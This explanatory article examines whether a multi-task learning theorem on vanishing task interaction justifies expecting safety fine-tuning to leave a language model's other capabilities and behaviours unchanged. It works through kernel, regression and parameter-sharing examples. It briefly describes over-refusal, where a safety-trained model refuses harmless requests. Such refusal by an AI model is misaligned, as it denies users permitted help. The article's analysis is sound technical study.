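# Does vanishing task interaction in multi-task learning predict that safety fine-tuning leaves the rest of a large model unchanged?

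## What do multi-task learning, negative transfer and safety fine-tuning mean?

Multi-task learning means training for several tasks together so that the data for each can help with the others. Safety fine-tuning means further training a trained language model so that it refuses harmful requests or otherwise behaves safely. A practical question is whether teaching a large model to refuse leaves everything else about it unchanged. *Asymptotic performance of regularized multi-task learning* (Chen and Gao, 2018) offers one apparent reason from learning theory to expect that it does. The paper proves that, for one family of classifiers, tasks stop affecting one another as the amount of data grows without limit.

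The theorem about vanishing task interaction does not justify predicting that safety fine-tuning leaves the rest of a large model unchanged. Some safety fine-tuning does leave a model's measured capabilities nearly unchanged, but the theorem does not explain why. The answer for capabilities also differs from the answer for behaviour such as tone, confidence and readiness to refuse.

### Tasks and interference

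A task is a kind of input together with the outputs someone wants for it. Translating text is a task, and so is refusing harmful requests. In *When Multi-Task Learning Works*, Wu, Zhang and Ré give the example of a customer-service chatbot that has to judge whether a message is positive or negative and also paraphrase sentences. A company could train a separate model for each task, or one model on both sets of examples.

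Suppose the company has few messages with sentiment labels but many paraphrase pairs. The model learns from the pairs that "I'd like my money back" and "please refund me" are the same request, which also helps it judge sentiment. But some pairs may present "fine" and "that's wonderful" as near equivalents. If the model learns from them to disregard tone, it will judge sentiment worse, because sentiment depends on tone. Task interaction is any influence, good or bad, that learning one task has on the result for another. Harmful interaction is called interference or, in much of the literature, negative transfer. *Sharing to learn and learning to share* (2021) notes that it can arise even between related tasks, since their requirements may contradict each other.

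There is a simple way to put a number on this. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, use a definition that comes down to one subtraction:

gap = test error with the other task's data − test error without it

The learning algorithm is the same in both terms. A positive gap means the other task interfered, and a negative gap means it helped. Zhang and colleagues add that computing the gap requires labelled examples of the task. This is an obstacle for something like a chatbot's tone, where a company may never have written down the right answers.

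A gap of zero, or "no interference" in this sense, also leaves room for a model's behavior to change a good deal. For example, two chatbots may each misread five messages in a hundred, but not the same five. The gap between their error rates is zero, yet some customers would get a different reply if one chatbot replaced the other.

### Training together and training in sequence

*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) describes replacing four separate neural networks, one for each of four tasks, with a single network that has a common hidden layer and trains on all four tasks in parallel. The separate networks cannot influence one another because nothing connects them. In the single network, internal features that arise for one task become available to the rest, though some hidden units may still specialise in one task. This design is usually called hard parameter sharing, meaning that all tasks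 share some or all of the network's weights. In the version that Wu and colleagues describe, each task keeps a small output component of its own. A language model normally shares more, using one set of weights to answer every request.

Caruana used extra tasks to improve a main task. When there was a trade-off, Caruana usually preferred to optimise one task at a time and let the extra ones degrade. A chatbot company that deploys a single model for everything can't let the other tasks degrade in this way.

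Instead of being trained together, tasks can be trained in sequence, each starting from the weights the previous one left. As Caruana observed, an earlier task can then help a later one, but not the reverse. Training on the later task can still harm performance on the earlier one, because it changes the weights without any examples of the earlier task to hold them in place. This loss is called forgetting. Caruana also described how to avoid it by keeping the old data and retraining on everything, or by generating substitute data from the earlier model if the original data is gone. Mixing such data into new training is now called replay.

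In joint training, the effect of the safety examples is the difference between the model and one trained without them, whereas in sequential training it is the difference between the model before and after the safety stage. A result about one of these differences need not hold for the other.

### What a statement about the limit leaves out

Chen and Gao's result is asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit. An effect vanishes in this limit if, for any tolerance we choose, the effect stays within it once there is enough data. Knowing only that an effect vanishes, we can't tell how much data is enough.

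*Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT* (Geyer, 2012) gives the example of an estimator that returns 42, whatever the data, until the sample size reaches ten billion, and returns the standard estimate from then on. In the limit it is exactly as good as the standard method, but on any smaller sample it is useless. The threshold is arbitrary and could be larger than any data set that will ever exist, so the problem remains even though language models train on more than ten billion words. Geyer quotes the statistician Lucien Le Cam, who wrote that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n", where n is the index that goes to infinity, usually the sample size.

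Geyer still treats such theorems as a useful heuristic for what to expect. They often work well in practice, but one has to check each case.

### How developers make a deployed model

Developers start with pretraining, in which they train a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Many then do mid-training on a smaller, more specialised selection. The later stages, together called post-training, turn the model into an assistant.

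In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses to requests. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same request, one better than the other. Its direct form, which *WildTrace* (2026) summarises, raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. An older form first trains a separate reward model to predict which responses people prefer, and then trains the language model to score well with it. *Value Drifts* (2025) describes the penalty usually added in the older form for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how much one model's output probabilities differ from another's.

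In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a reward model, another language model acting as a judge, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Reinforcement learning overlaps with preference optimisation, which can also involve training against a reward model.

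Safety data can enter at nearly every stage of training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models, gives an unusually specific account. The company filtered sexual content and sensitive personal information out of the pretraining text. It then trained two models separately. One went through large-scale reinforcement learning for coding, reasoning and tool use. The other, a "teacher" for alignment and safety, had its own supervised and reinforcement learning stages. Finally, the company merged the two by distillation, training a single model to reproduce what its teachers would do. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the safety teacher's supervised data and had a fixed weight of 5% in its reinforcement learning mix.

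Those examples included harmless requests that look harmful, because a model that has learned to refuse may start refusing harmless requests too, which is called over-refusal. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) also addresses over-refusal in its preference data, with pairs in which a needless refusal is the worse response. Safety data can also come earlier, as in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), which trains the model to reason about safety before post-training.

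So safety fine-tuning is usually both joint and sequential. Within a stage, safety examples are mixed with examples of other tasks. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) notes that each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, so a single run cannot separate a stage's effect from the effects of earlier stages. Some developers order the stages to prevent later training from undoing earlier training. In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), the stage that trains a model to resist instructions injected into its input comes last, so that the general-capability stages cannot weaken that resistance.

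### Capability and behaviour

A capability is what a model can do when asked, while a behaviour, as used here, is what it tends to do. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* and call the tendencies propensities.

Capability and behaviour don't divide cleanly between pretraining and post-training. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) credits pretraining with linguistic competence and knowledge of the world, and post-training with adapting the model to follow instructions and be helpful. But according to *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published post-training recipe, a strong supervised stage also elicits much of a model's capability and sets the baseline that reinforcement learning builds on. If post-training can draw out capability, it can presumably also suppress it, so safety fine-tuning may change more than behaviour.

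Capability and behaviour also differ in what counts as harm. More capability helps with success at a task, or at least doesn't hurt, but a behavioural tendency can do harm by being either too strong or too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance is the best option on average, since it is worth $15 and the 1% chance is worth only $5. A reckless agent takes the 1% chance and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10, so both choose badly even if both can do the arithmetic. Refusal works the same way. A chatbot can give one customer's address to another if it refuses too little, or prevent customers from changing their own address if it refuses too much.

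For capabilities, then, a developer mostly needs to know whether scores have fallen. This loss is called the alignment tax or, in some papers, the safety tax. For behaviours, a change in either direction matters. The two are also hard to test separately. For example, a model that refuses a chemistry question gets no marks for it, even if it knows the answer. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, argue for reporting capability and behavioural robustness as separate layers of evidence instead of combining them into one safety score.

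### The inference in four steps

In the technical literature, the claim that safety training doesn't harm the rest of a model appears as a practical observation. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), for instance, describes training on a mix of ordinary prompts and harmful ones paired with refusals, and says that the model learns to reject harmful inputs "typically without degrading general capabilities". An argument from the theorem would go further by giving a reason to expect this result in advance. The argument that follows is a reconstruction, not any author's stated position, and Chen and Gao limited their own analysis to kernel methods.

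1. As data grow, the interaction between tasks trained together vanishes.
2. Safety training is one task among the many that a language model learns.
3. Developers train large models on a great deal of data.
4. Therefore safety training leaves the rest of the model as it was.

The argument has some pull. Step 2 fits the arithmetic of supervised fine-tuning, which minimises a single average over general and safety examples. If safety examples are a share p of the data and every example counts equally, the quantity to minimise is

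(1 − p) × general loss + p × safety loss

which has the same form as a multi-task objective with two tasks. For Reflection's safety teacher, p would be 0.016. (Examples rarely do count equally. In *Rufus-Air*, the largest category by number of examples supplies far fewer training tokens than its count suggests.) As for step 3, Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, and it is natural to feel that if any amount of data is close to unlimited, this must be. Later sections test each of the steps, beginning with what Chen and Gao proved.

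## What was proved about task interaction as data grows?

Chen and Gao proved that, for one family of classifiers, the error on every task approaches the lowest possible error as data grows, even though training ties the tasks together. Classifiers trained on a single task approach the same lowest error. The difference in error between training with and without the other tasks must therefore shrink to zero, so step 1 of the argument is true for these classifiers.

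*Efficacy of regularized multi-task learning based on SVM models* (Chen, Fang and colleagues) was first posted in 2018, revised in 2022 with two more coauthors, and published in a journal in 2024. In the revision, the guaranteed rate at which task interaction vanishes as data grows is slower and depends on an extra assumption.

### Separate functions with a pull between them

Suppose an email provider wants a spam filter for each of its users. Each user's filter is a task. The users agree about most emails, but one counts newsletters as spam and another reads them. Chen and Gao give each task t its own function f_t, which takes an email and returns a number that is positive for spam and negative for non-spam.

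The functions come from a space defined by a kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are. With the Gaussian kernel, similarity falls off smoothly with distance, and each function is in effect a weighted sum of smooth bumps. This kernel is universal, meaning such sums can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like. The space's norm, ‖f‖, is larger for functions that take large values or change abruptly.

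Training then minimises

total hinge loss + ρ₁ Σ (m_t/N) ‖f_t‖² + ρ₂ Σ (m_t/N) ‖f_t − f̄‖²

Here N is the total number of examples, m_t is the number for task t, and f̄ is the mean of all the functions, weighted by each task's share of the examples. The hinge loss on an example x with correct label y (+1 or −1) is max(0, 1 − y f(x)). It is zero when the function gets the label right by a margin of at least 1, and otherwise equals the shortfall. The ρ₁ term keeps each function simple. The ρ₂ term is the only connection between the tasks, and it pulls each user's filter towards the average filter.

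In an equivalent form of the model, each filter is the sum of a common part and an individual part, with a penalty λ₁ on the individual parts and λ₂ on the common part. The ratio ρ₂/ρ₁ then equals λ₁/λ₂, so penalising the individual parts more heavily strengthens the pull.

However strong the pull is, two filters can differ as much as needed to fit the data, provided that the better fit outweighs the penalty. Chen and Gao consider this a major advantage of the model, because the best filter for each user always remains available. They warn that forcing tasks to share part of their functions could rule that filter out. A language model, by contrast, has no separate function f_t for each task.

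### How the proof works

The Bayes rule for a task assigns each input its more likely label. If a user marks 70% of emails of a certain kind as spam, the Bayes rule labels all of them spam and mislabels 30% of them. No classifier that uses only the email can do better. The Bayes error is this rule's average error, and a classifier's excess error is its own average error minus the Bayes error. Chen and Gao bound the average excess error over all tasks, weighting each task by p(t), the probability that a new example belongs to task t.

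Error rates are hard to work with because they jump whenever a function changes sign, so the proof uses hinge loss instead. A classifier's excess error never exceeds its excess hinge loss, so it is enough to show that the excess hinge loss goes to zero. The proof does this by splitting the excess hinge loss into three parts.

The sample error arises because training evaluates functions on a finite sample. A flexible function can fit the training examples better than new ones, especially if its norm is large, and the ρ₁ penalty limits the norm. The function that is zero everywhere has a hinge loss of 1 on each example, so its total loss is N and its penalty is zero. The trained functions minimise the whole objective, so their penalties can't exceed N, which gives ‖f_t‖ ≤ N/√(ρ₁m_t). For a task with a fixed share of the data, this bound grows like √N. For functions with norms up to R, the sample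 error can be roughly √(R/N), which is N^(−1/4) when R = √N. The precise order is N^(−1/4+ε) for any ε > 0.

The regularisation error combines the penalties with the error from approximating a Bayes rule by a smooth function. A Bayes rule takes only the values +1 and −1, so it usually jumps between them, while every function in the Gaussian kernel's space is smooth. A smooth function can approximate a jump closely only by being steep, which raises its norm. With norms up to R, the smallest approximation error is of order (log R)^(−s/4), where s describes how smooth the Bayes rule is. The penalties add at most (ρ₁ + 2ρ₂)R²/N. For this to vanish, R has to grow more slowly than √N, so log R stays below half of log N, and the approximation error is of order (log N)^(−s/4).

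Finally, a frequency error arises only when there are several tasks. Training weights each task by its observed share m_t/N, whereas the theorem concerns the true shares p(t). These differ by about N^(−1/2+ε). The difference affects only penalties that the proof has already divided by N, so the frequency error is of order N^(−3/2+ε).

The regularisation error shrinks far more slowly than the rest, so it sets the rate. In the 2018 version, Theorem 4 bounds the average excess error by a constant times (log N)^(−s), where s is an unspecified positive number, but the proof in the supplement arrives at (log N)^(−s/4). Chen and colleagues use this second expression in the theorem and define s by assuming that each Bayes rule is part of a function in the Sobolev space H^s. Roughly speaking, functions in this space have s derivatives, though s need not be a whole number. Both versions of the bound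 hold with probability 1 over the random draw of the data.

Only the rate depends on the smoothness assumption. Because the kernel is universal, for any tolerance its space contains a function within that tolerance of the Bayes rule on average. This function has a fixed norm, so the penalty on it, divided by N, goes to zero as N grows. The error therefore still approaches the Bayes error without the assumption, but at an unknown speed.

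A corollary extends the result from the average excess error to the excess error of each task. No task can have a negative excess error, so if the average is close to zero, every task's must be too. The guarantee is weaker for rare tasks. The average includes p(t) times the excess error of task t, so that excess error is at most the average divided by p(t). For a task that supplies 1% of the examples, the bound is a hundred times looser than the bound on the average.

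The corollary also concerns only error rates, which can match even when individual answers differ, as with the two chatbots that misread different messages. If a user marks 51% of some kind of email as spam, calling all of it "not spam" instead of "spam" raises the error rate on those emails by only two percentage points. If the labels are split exactly evenly, both answers give the same error rate, so two filters can both reach the Bayes error and still disagree permanently about such emails.

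### Why the pull fades

Joint and single-task training have the same limit, and from this Chen and Gao infer that the interaction vanishes. Intuitively, they explain, the hinge loss is a sum over examples, so it grows as examples arrive while the penalty coefficients stay fixed, and the data eventually outweigh the penalties. Chen and Gao point out that this gives the model a capacity for "self-correction" if someone includes unrelated tasks by mistake.

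We can see the pull weaken in a much simpler problem. Two tasks each consist of estimating a single number, the mean of some population, from n samples. Let x̄₁ and x̄₂ be the two sample means, and let the estimates w₁ and w₂ minimise

Σ (x₁ᵢ − w₁)² + Σ (x₂ᵢ − w₂)² + ρ (w₁ − w₂)²

Setting the derivative with respect to w₁ to zero gives n(w₁ − x̄₁) + ρ(w₁ − w₂) = 0, and task 2 gives the mirror image. Subtracting one from the other shows that w₁ − w₂ = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) × n/(n + 2ρ). Substituting this back, the estimate for task 1 lies away from its own sample mean, in the direction of the other one, by

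ρ/(n + 2ρ) × the gap between the sample means

With ρ = 10 and a gap of 1, the pull is 0.333 for n = 10, 0.083 for n = 100 and 0.0098 for n = 1,000. It shrinks because the amount of data grows while the penalty coefficient stays fixed.

The interaction vanishes only if both tasks receive more data. If task 1 stays at 10 samples while task 2 grows without limit, the pull on task 1 rises from 0.333 towards 0.5, because the penalty linking the tasks stays fixed while task 2's estimate becomes more certain. The theorem rules out this case by giving each task a fixed positive share of the examples, so every task's sample grows with N.

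The formula doesn't tell us whether the pull helps or harms. Chen and colleagues work out a similar case for classification, where each task is to find the best threshold between two overlapping groups on a line. With equal sample sizes, the weight that task 1 gives to the other task's data is G = ρ/(n + 2ρ), exactly as above, if ρ stands for a quarter of their λ₁. If both tasks have the same spread σ and their true best thresholds differ by Δ, the mean squared error of task 1's threshold is

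(1 − G)²σ²/n + G²σ²/n + G²Δ²

The excess error is approximately proportional to the mean squared error of the estimated threshold, which is σ²/n when task 1 is learned alone. Relying partly on the other task's data helps by reducing the noise, but interferes by shifting the estimate away from task 1's true threshold if Δ isn't zero. The table gives the mean squared error as a multiple of its value for task 1 alone, with ρ = 10 and σ = 1.

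| Examples per task | Weight on the other task | Identical tasks (Δ = 0) | Different tasks (Δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.333 | 0.56 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 0.083 | 0.85 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.0098 | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

Both the help and the harm from the other task eventually disappear, but the harm shrinks slowly at first relative to the error without that task. Between 10 and 100 examples, the weight on the other task falls by three quarters, and the error it adds falls from 0.067 to 0.005. But the error without the other task also falls, by a factor of ten, so the other task still raises the error by 54%, down from 67%. This percentage falls much further only with many more examples.

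### How slow the guarantee is

The bound on excess error shrinks slowly as the number of examples, N, grows. If the unknown constant in front of it is set to 1, with s = 1 and natural logarithms, the 2018 expression, (log N)^(−s), is 0.109 at N = 10,000 and 0.054 at N = 100 million, so halving the bound requires squaring N. With the exponent in the revision, the two values are 0.574 and 0.483, and halving the bound requires raising N to the 16th power, for example from 10⁴ to 10⁶⁴.

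Assuming s = 1 is usually too generous, because a Bayes rule that switches from one label to the other has a jump. The proof in *Optimal stability of regularized spectral differentiation in Sobolev spaces* (2026) shows that a function equal to 1 on an interval and 0 elsewhere belongs to H^s only if s is less than 1/2. *Fourier transform and regularity of characteristic functions* (2015) gives the same limit in several dimensions for regions with smooth boundaries, and the limit can be lower for jagged ones. If no inputs fall near the boundary, the limit doesn't apply, since a smooth function can change from one label to the other in that gap. Otherwise the exponent s/4 is below 1/8, and halving the bound requires raising N to at least the 256th power. As N grows from ten thousand to 23.8 trillion, the number of tokens in Beam's pretraining, (log N)^(−1/8) falls only from 0.76 to 0.65.

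But it is an upper bound, and actual errors can fall much faster. For a single task, *Fast rates for support vector machines using Gaussian kernels* (2007) proves rates as fast as 1/n for some distributions if the tuning parameters are chosen optimally. *Learning rates for classification with Gaussian kernels* (2017) extends such results to more cases. In a simulation with two similar tasks, Chen and colleagues report that the excess error of the multi-task classifier fell by 85%, from 0.0053 with 200 examples to 0.0008 with 3,200, while (log N)^(−1/8) falls by 5% over the same range.

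There is also reason to think the slow rate has little to do with task interaction. The pull ρ₂ enters the largest part of the bound only through (ρ₁ + 2ρ₂)R²/N. If the norm R grows like N^(1/4), this term becomes (ρ₁ + 2ρ₂)/√N, and the only drawback is a larger constant in front of the logarithmic term. The remaining slowness comes from approximating a jump with smooth functions. Single-task classifiers face the same difficulty, and the same logarithmic bound applies to them. The theorem shows that joint and separate training reach the same limit, but it doesn't give the distance between them before then. In the two-means problem, this distance shrinks like 1/n.

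### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues also looked at the distance directly. In their simulations, each task was to separate two overlapping clouds of points in the plane, and the second task's clouds lay either close to the first's or far from them. Each point on their curves is an average over 2,000 random experiments. When data was scarce, joint training had lower excess error than separate training on similar tasks, but could have higher excess error on dissimilar ones. In every case, the curves for joint and separate training converged as the number of samples grew. Three other multi-task methods, tested only on the similar tasks, followed the same pattern.

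From this they conjecture that joint training changes only the factor multiplying the convergence rate (the "pre-convergence-rate factor"), not the rate itself. They show this for the threshold problem, but it remains a conjecture for the kernel classifiers the theorem covers.

They then used records from two Chinese blast furnaces, 794 from one and 800 from the other, to predict whether the silicon content of the iron would be above or below a cut-off, treating each furnace as a task. They trained on 100 to 490 records of the first furnace, tested on 300 others and averaged the results over 10,000 random splits. The curves for joint and separate training again started apart and overlapped once there were enough training records. A third classifier had no penalties and, by their account, treated the two furnaces as one. It beat the penalised joint classifier when records were few, because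 the furnaces are similar, but did worse than both others when records were plentiful.

These problems are small, with a handful of inputs and one yes-or-no answer. The results support the theorem's qualitative claim on both real and artificial data, and they show that a few hundred examples can be enough for problems this small. We can't infer from them how many examples a much harder problem would need.

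### When other tasks stop helping

Ashton and Sollich (2012), in *Learning curves for multi-task Gaussian process regression*, had already found a related effect. They studied regression, where the output is a number rather than a label, and calculated average errors at each sample size instead of bounding them.

Gaussian process regression starts with a probability distribution over functions, called the prior, and updates it on noisy examples. Some priors favour smooth functions and others rough ones. With several tasks, the prior also specifies how strongly their functions are correlated. Ashton and Sollich write this correlation as ρ, but we use c here to avoid confusion with the penalty. If c = 0, the other task carries no information, and if c = 1, the two tasks are the same. Their Bayes error is the average squared error of the best prediction from the data so far. Unlike a classifier's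 Bayes error, it goes to zero as data accumulate.

For a single task, their approximation to the learning curve is

error = Σᵢ 1 / (1/λᵢ + n/(σ² + error))

The prior treats the unknown function as a sum of standard patterns, and λᵢ is the prior variance of pattern i. Each of the n examples carries information about every pattern, but the measurement noise σ² and the remaining uncertainty about the function make that information less precise. This remaining uncertainty is the error itself, so the error appears on both sides of the equation and has to be solved for. With several tasks, each task has its own equation, and the correlations between tasks link the equations. Ashton and Sollich derived them by treating the addition of one example as a continuous change and averaging a numerator and a denominator separately, so the results are approximate. In their simulations with two tasks, the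 predicted errors were generally somewhat too low but followed the trends well.

Those simulations gave three-quarters of the examples to task 2 and tracked the error on task 1. With few examples, a higher correlation between the tasks clearly lowered the error. As examples accumulated, the curves for every correlation c below 1 moved towards the curve for c = 0, where task 2 has no effect on the error. Ashton and Sollich call this asymptotic uselessness, and it was strongest for smooth functions.

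Their analysis of many equally correlated tasks explains why. Learning is collective at first, because examples from any task reveal the component they all share. The error on every task falls to a plateau of 1 − c times its starting value, even while most tasks have no examples of their own. With 200 tasks and c of about 0.89, the plateau is at about 0.11. Reducing the error further requires examples of each task, because the remaining error comes from the part of each function that is specific to that task.

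This individual part has a variance of only 1 − c, so there is less left to get wrong, and the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − c. But a fainter signal under the same noise is harder to learn, and each example is worth only 1 − c as much as before. If errors fall like n^(−α), that loss multiplies the error by (1 − c)^(−α). Together, the two effects multiply the error by

(1 − c)^(1−α)

This is the multi-task gain, the error with the other tasks' examples divided by the error without them. A value of 1 means the other tasks' examples don't help. For functions of a single variable with r derivatives, the exponent is α = (2r + 1)/(2r + 2). As the functions become smoother, α approaches 1 and the benefit disappears for any c below 1.

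| Correlation c | No derivative (r = 0) | One derivative | Four derivatives | Infinitely smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1 |

(Ashton and Sollich's example of a rough prior, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck kernel, belongs in the first column. They list it with r = 1, but its functions are nowhere differentiable, and their own formula then implies r = 0.)

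For rough functions, then, the interaction never fully vanishes when measured as a ratio of the error with the other tasks to the error without them. With a correlation of 0.9 and no derivatives, the other tasks reduce the error to about a third of what it would otherwise be, however much data there is. The absolute difference still goes to zero because both errors do. Chen and Gao's theorem concerns only this difference, so the two results are consistent, but "the interaction vanishes" is a weaker claim than it sounds when the errors vanish too.

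Ashton and Sollich's analysis also mainly shows that tasks stop helping each other as data grows. They assume that the prior is correct, including the correlation between the tasks. Under that assumption, extra examples from another task can't make predictions worse on average, because a learner that knows exactly how the tasks are related can weight each example properly. The assumption rules out interference from the start, so the analysis can't show that interference disappears with more data. They leave to future work the case in which the correlations have to be estimated from data.

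In the two-means problem with σ = 1, a penalty of ρ = 10 is exactly right if the gap between the true means varies across pairs of tasks with a standard deviation of about 0.32. For such pairs, the penalty reduces the error on average at every sample size. For a pair whose true means are 1 apart, the same penalty raises the mean squared error by two-thirds when each task has 10 examples.

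## Does interference still vanish when tasks share parameters?

Interference may not vanish when tasks share parameters. If two tasks share a weight but have different best values for it, training settles on a value between the two, and more data only determines that value more precisely. Interference can still vanish if the shared part of the model has enough capacity for a good solution to every task, or if the same solution suits them all.

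Chen and Gao warned that forced sharing could rule out a task's best classifier. At the end of their paper, they consider a design in which each task's function is f₀ + g_t, where the shared function f₀ must come from one part of the kernel's space and the individual function g_t from another. This design allows fewer combinations of functions than their theorem does, and they conclude that a task's classifier can no longer come arbitrarily close to its Bayes rule.

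If g_t can only be a constant in the email provider example, each user's filter can be stricter or more lenient than the common one, but all the filters rank emails by suspiciousness in the same order. If one user wants newsletters but not shop offers, and another wants the offers but not the newsletters, no common ranking suits both, however many labelled emails the provider has. Chen and Gao's conclusion is an intuition rather than a theorem, and it is too general as stated, because users who differ only in strictness would lose nothing under this design.

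### One weight for two tasks

In the two-means problem, each task had its own estimate and a penalty pulled the two estimates together. Suppose instead that both tasks have to use a single estimate w, which minimises

Σ (x₁ᵢ − w)² + Σ (x₂ᵢ − w)²

The solution is the mean of all the data. If the true means are Δ apart, w lies on average

n₂/(n₁ + n₂) × Δ

away from task 1's true mean. Only the proportions of the data matter here, so multiplying both samples by a million leaves this bias as it was. If task 2 supplies 1.6% of the examples, like the safety data in the supervised mix for Reflection's safety teacher, w lies 1.6% of the gap away from task 1's mean and 98.4% of the gap away from task 2's. The rarer task bears nearly all of the compromise.

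As before, using the other task's data also reduces the noise. If each example has noise variance σ², the mean squared error for task 1 is

σ²/(n₁ + n₂) + (n₂/(n₁ + n₂))² Δ²

compared with σ²/n₁ for task 1 alone. A little algebra shows that sharing gives the lower error exactly when

Δ² < σ² (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The right-hand side is the variance of the difference between the two sample means, so sharing helps as long as the gap between the tasks is small compared with the noise in measuring it. As both samples grow, the right-hand side goes to zero, and sharing eventually stops helping if there is any gap between the tasks.

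With equal samples, σ = 1 and a gap of 0.2, the change occurs at 50 examples per task. The table shows the error on task 1 divided by its error when learned alone, for the earlier model with a penalty of ρ = 10 and for a model with one shared weight.

| Examples per task | Separate weights with a penalty | One shared weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 1.50 |
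| 1,000 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 100.5 |

With 10 examples per task, the two models help equally. With more examples, the effect of the penalty fades, as we would expect from Chen and Gao's theorem, but the shared weight goes from helping to harming. Its error falls from 0.06 to about 0.01 and then levels off, while the error of separate learning keeps falling.

Sharing one parameter between the tasks is equivalent to an infinitely strong penalty. As ρ goes to infinity, the weight on the other task's data, ρ/(n + 2ρ), approaches 1/2 at every sample size n.

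### Two tasks with many weights

A real model has many weights, and two tasks may need similar values for some and different values for others. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotics for Quantifying Heterogeneous Transfers*, analyzed this for linear regression, where each prediction is a weighted sum of p input features. Hard parameter sharing fits a single vector of p weights to n₁ examples of a source task and n₂ examples of a target task, while ordinary least squares uses only the target examples. They compare the two methods' errors on the target task.

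Sharing parameters always reduces the variance, the part of the error due to noise in the examples, because the fit averages over more examples. It also adds bias, because the source task has different true weights. Least squares on the target alone has no bias, so sharing lowers the error only when the reduction in variance exceeds the added bias.

If the features are independent with unit variance in both tasks, and D is the distance between the two true weight vectors, the formulas of Yang and colleagues give

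variance = σ² p/(N − p)

bias = D² × [(n₁/N)² + p n₁n₂/(N²(N − p))]

where N = n₁ + n₂. The term (n₁/N)² is the same squared proportion as in the two-means problem. The other term comes from having many features, and it disappears when examples greatly outnumber features. The formulas are exact in a limit where n₁, n₂ and p all grow in fixed proportion, but they already matched simulations with 100 features closely.

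In those simulations the target task had 300 examples and the noise variance was 1/4, so least squares on the target alone has an excess error of 0.125. The two weight vectors shared a common part, and each also had a random part whose size depended on a parameter µ, with D² averaging 2µ². The table shows the excess error on the target as source examples are added, for the four values of µ that Yang and colleagues plotted. These errors were calculated from the formulas.

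| Source examples | µ = 0.2 | µ = 0.3 | µ = 0.35 | µ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.093 | 0.106 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| 300 | 0.074 | 0.104 | 0.124 | 0.172 |
| 1,000 | 0.069 | 0.130 | 0.169 | 0.266 |
| No limit | 0.080 | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.405 |

At µ = 0.45 the source task harms the target from the start. At 0.35 it helps up to about 320 source examples and harms beyond that, and at 0.3 the change comes at about 836. At 0.2 it helps however many examples there are. (The paper's introduction groups µ = 0.2 with the cases that eventually turn harmful, but its own proposition rules this out.)

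With unlimited source data, the shared weights become the source task's own weights, and their error on the target is D². If D² is below 0.125, which means µ is below 0.25, these weights still do better on the target than weights learned from 300 noisy target examples. Above µ of about 0.43, even the first few source examples add more error through bias than they remove by reducing variance.

In this set-up the target never gets more data, but Yang and colleagues also analyse several tasks that all have the same inputs and the same number of examples, n. The tasks share a set of r weight vectors, fewer than the number of tasks, and each task uses its own combination of them. For features with unit variance, sharing raises the average error for any r once µ² exceeds σ²p/(n − p). This threshold is also the error of a task learned alone, and it shrinks as n grows. With 100 features and the same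 noise as before, tasks with µ = 0.2 benefit from sharing up to about 725 examples each, and tasks with µ = 0.1 up to about 2,600. Enough data for every task therefore makes sharing harmful unless the tasks are identical.

Yang and colleagues find that sharing parameters always helps when two tasks have the same true weights but different input distributions, though the size of the benefit varies. The bias comes from differences in the true weights. So in this model, the fact that two tasks' inputs look different doesn't imply that the tasks can't interfere, or that they must.

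When the tasks differ too much, Yang and colleagues recommend using fewer source examples or none. They prove that choosing between sharing and learning alone in this way has the best possible worst-case performance, up to a constant factor. But this choice is meant to help one target task, and a developer who needs a single set of weights to perform both tasks can't discard either task.

### Room for more than one solution

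The compromise so far was unavoidable because the tasks had too few weights between them. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) studies what happens as the shared part grows. In its model, a shared module turns the input into r numbers, where r is called the module's capacity, and each of k tasks combines these numbers using its own output weights.

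They prove for linear regression that if r is at least k, training has an optimum at which every task gets the same solution it would have had alone. One of the shared module's r numbers can be used for each task, and the task's output weights can give zero weight to the others, so the tasks neither interfere with nor help one another. If r is smaller than k, the tasks have to share numbers and can interfere destructively. With two tasks and r = 1, for example, both tasks can have their own best solutions only if the weight vectors of those solutions lie along the same line.

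Wu and colleagues therefore recommend limiting capacity, since they want tasks to help each other. They tested this on six text classification tasks using an LSTM, an older kind of neural network for text. The shared network did best with a capacity of 100, averaging 85.1% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the best separate networks, which had a combined capacity of 1,205. But accuracy at classifying types of question fell from 85.7% to 78.7%, and accuracy at telling subjective sentences from objective ones fell by two points. The capacity that was best on average was too small, or otherwise unsuitable, for these two tasks.

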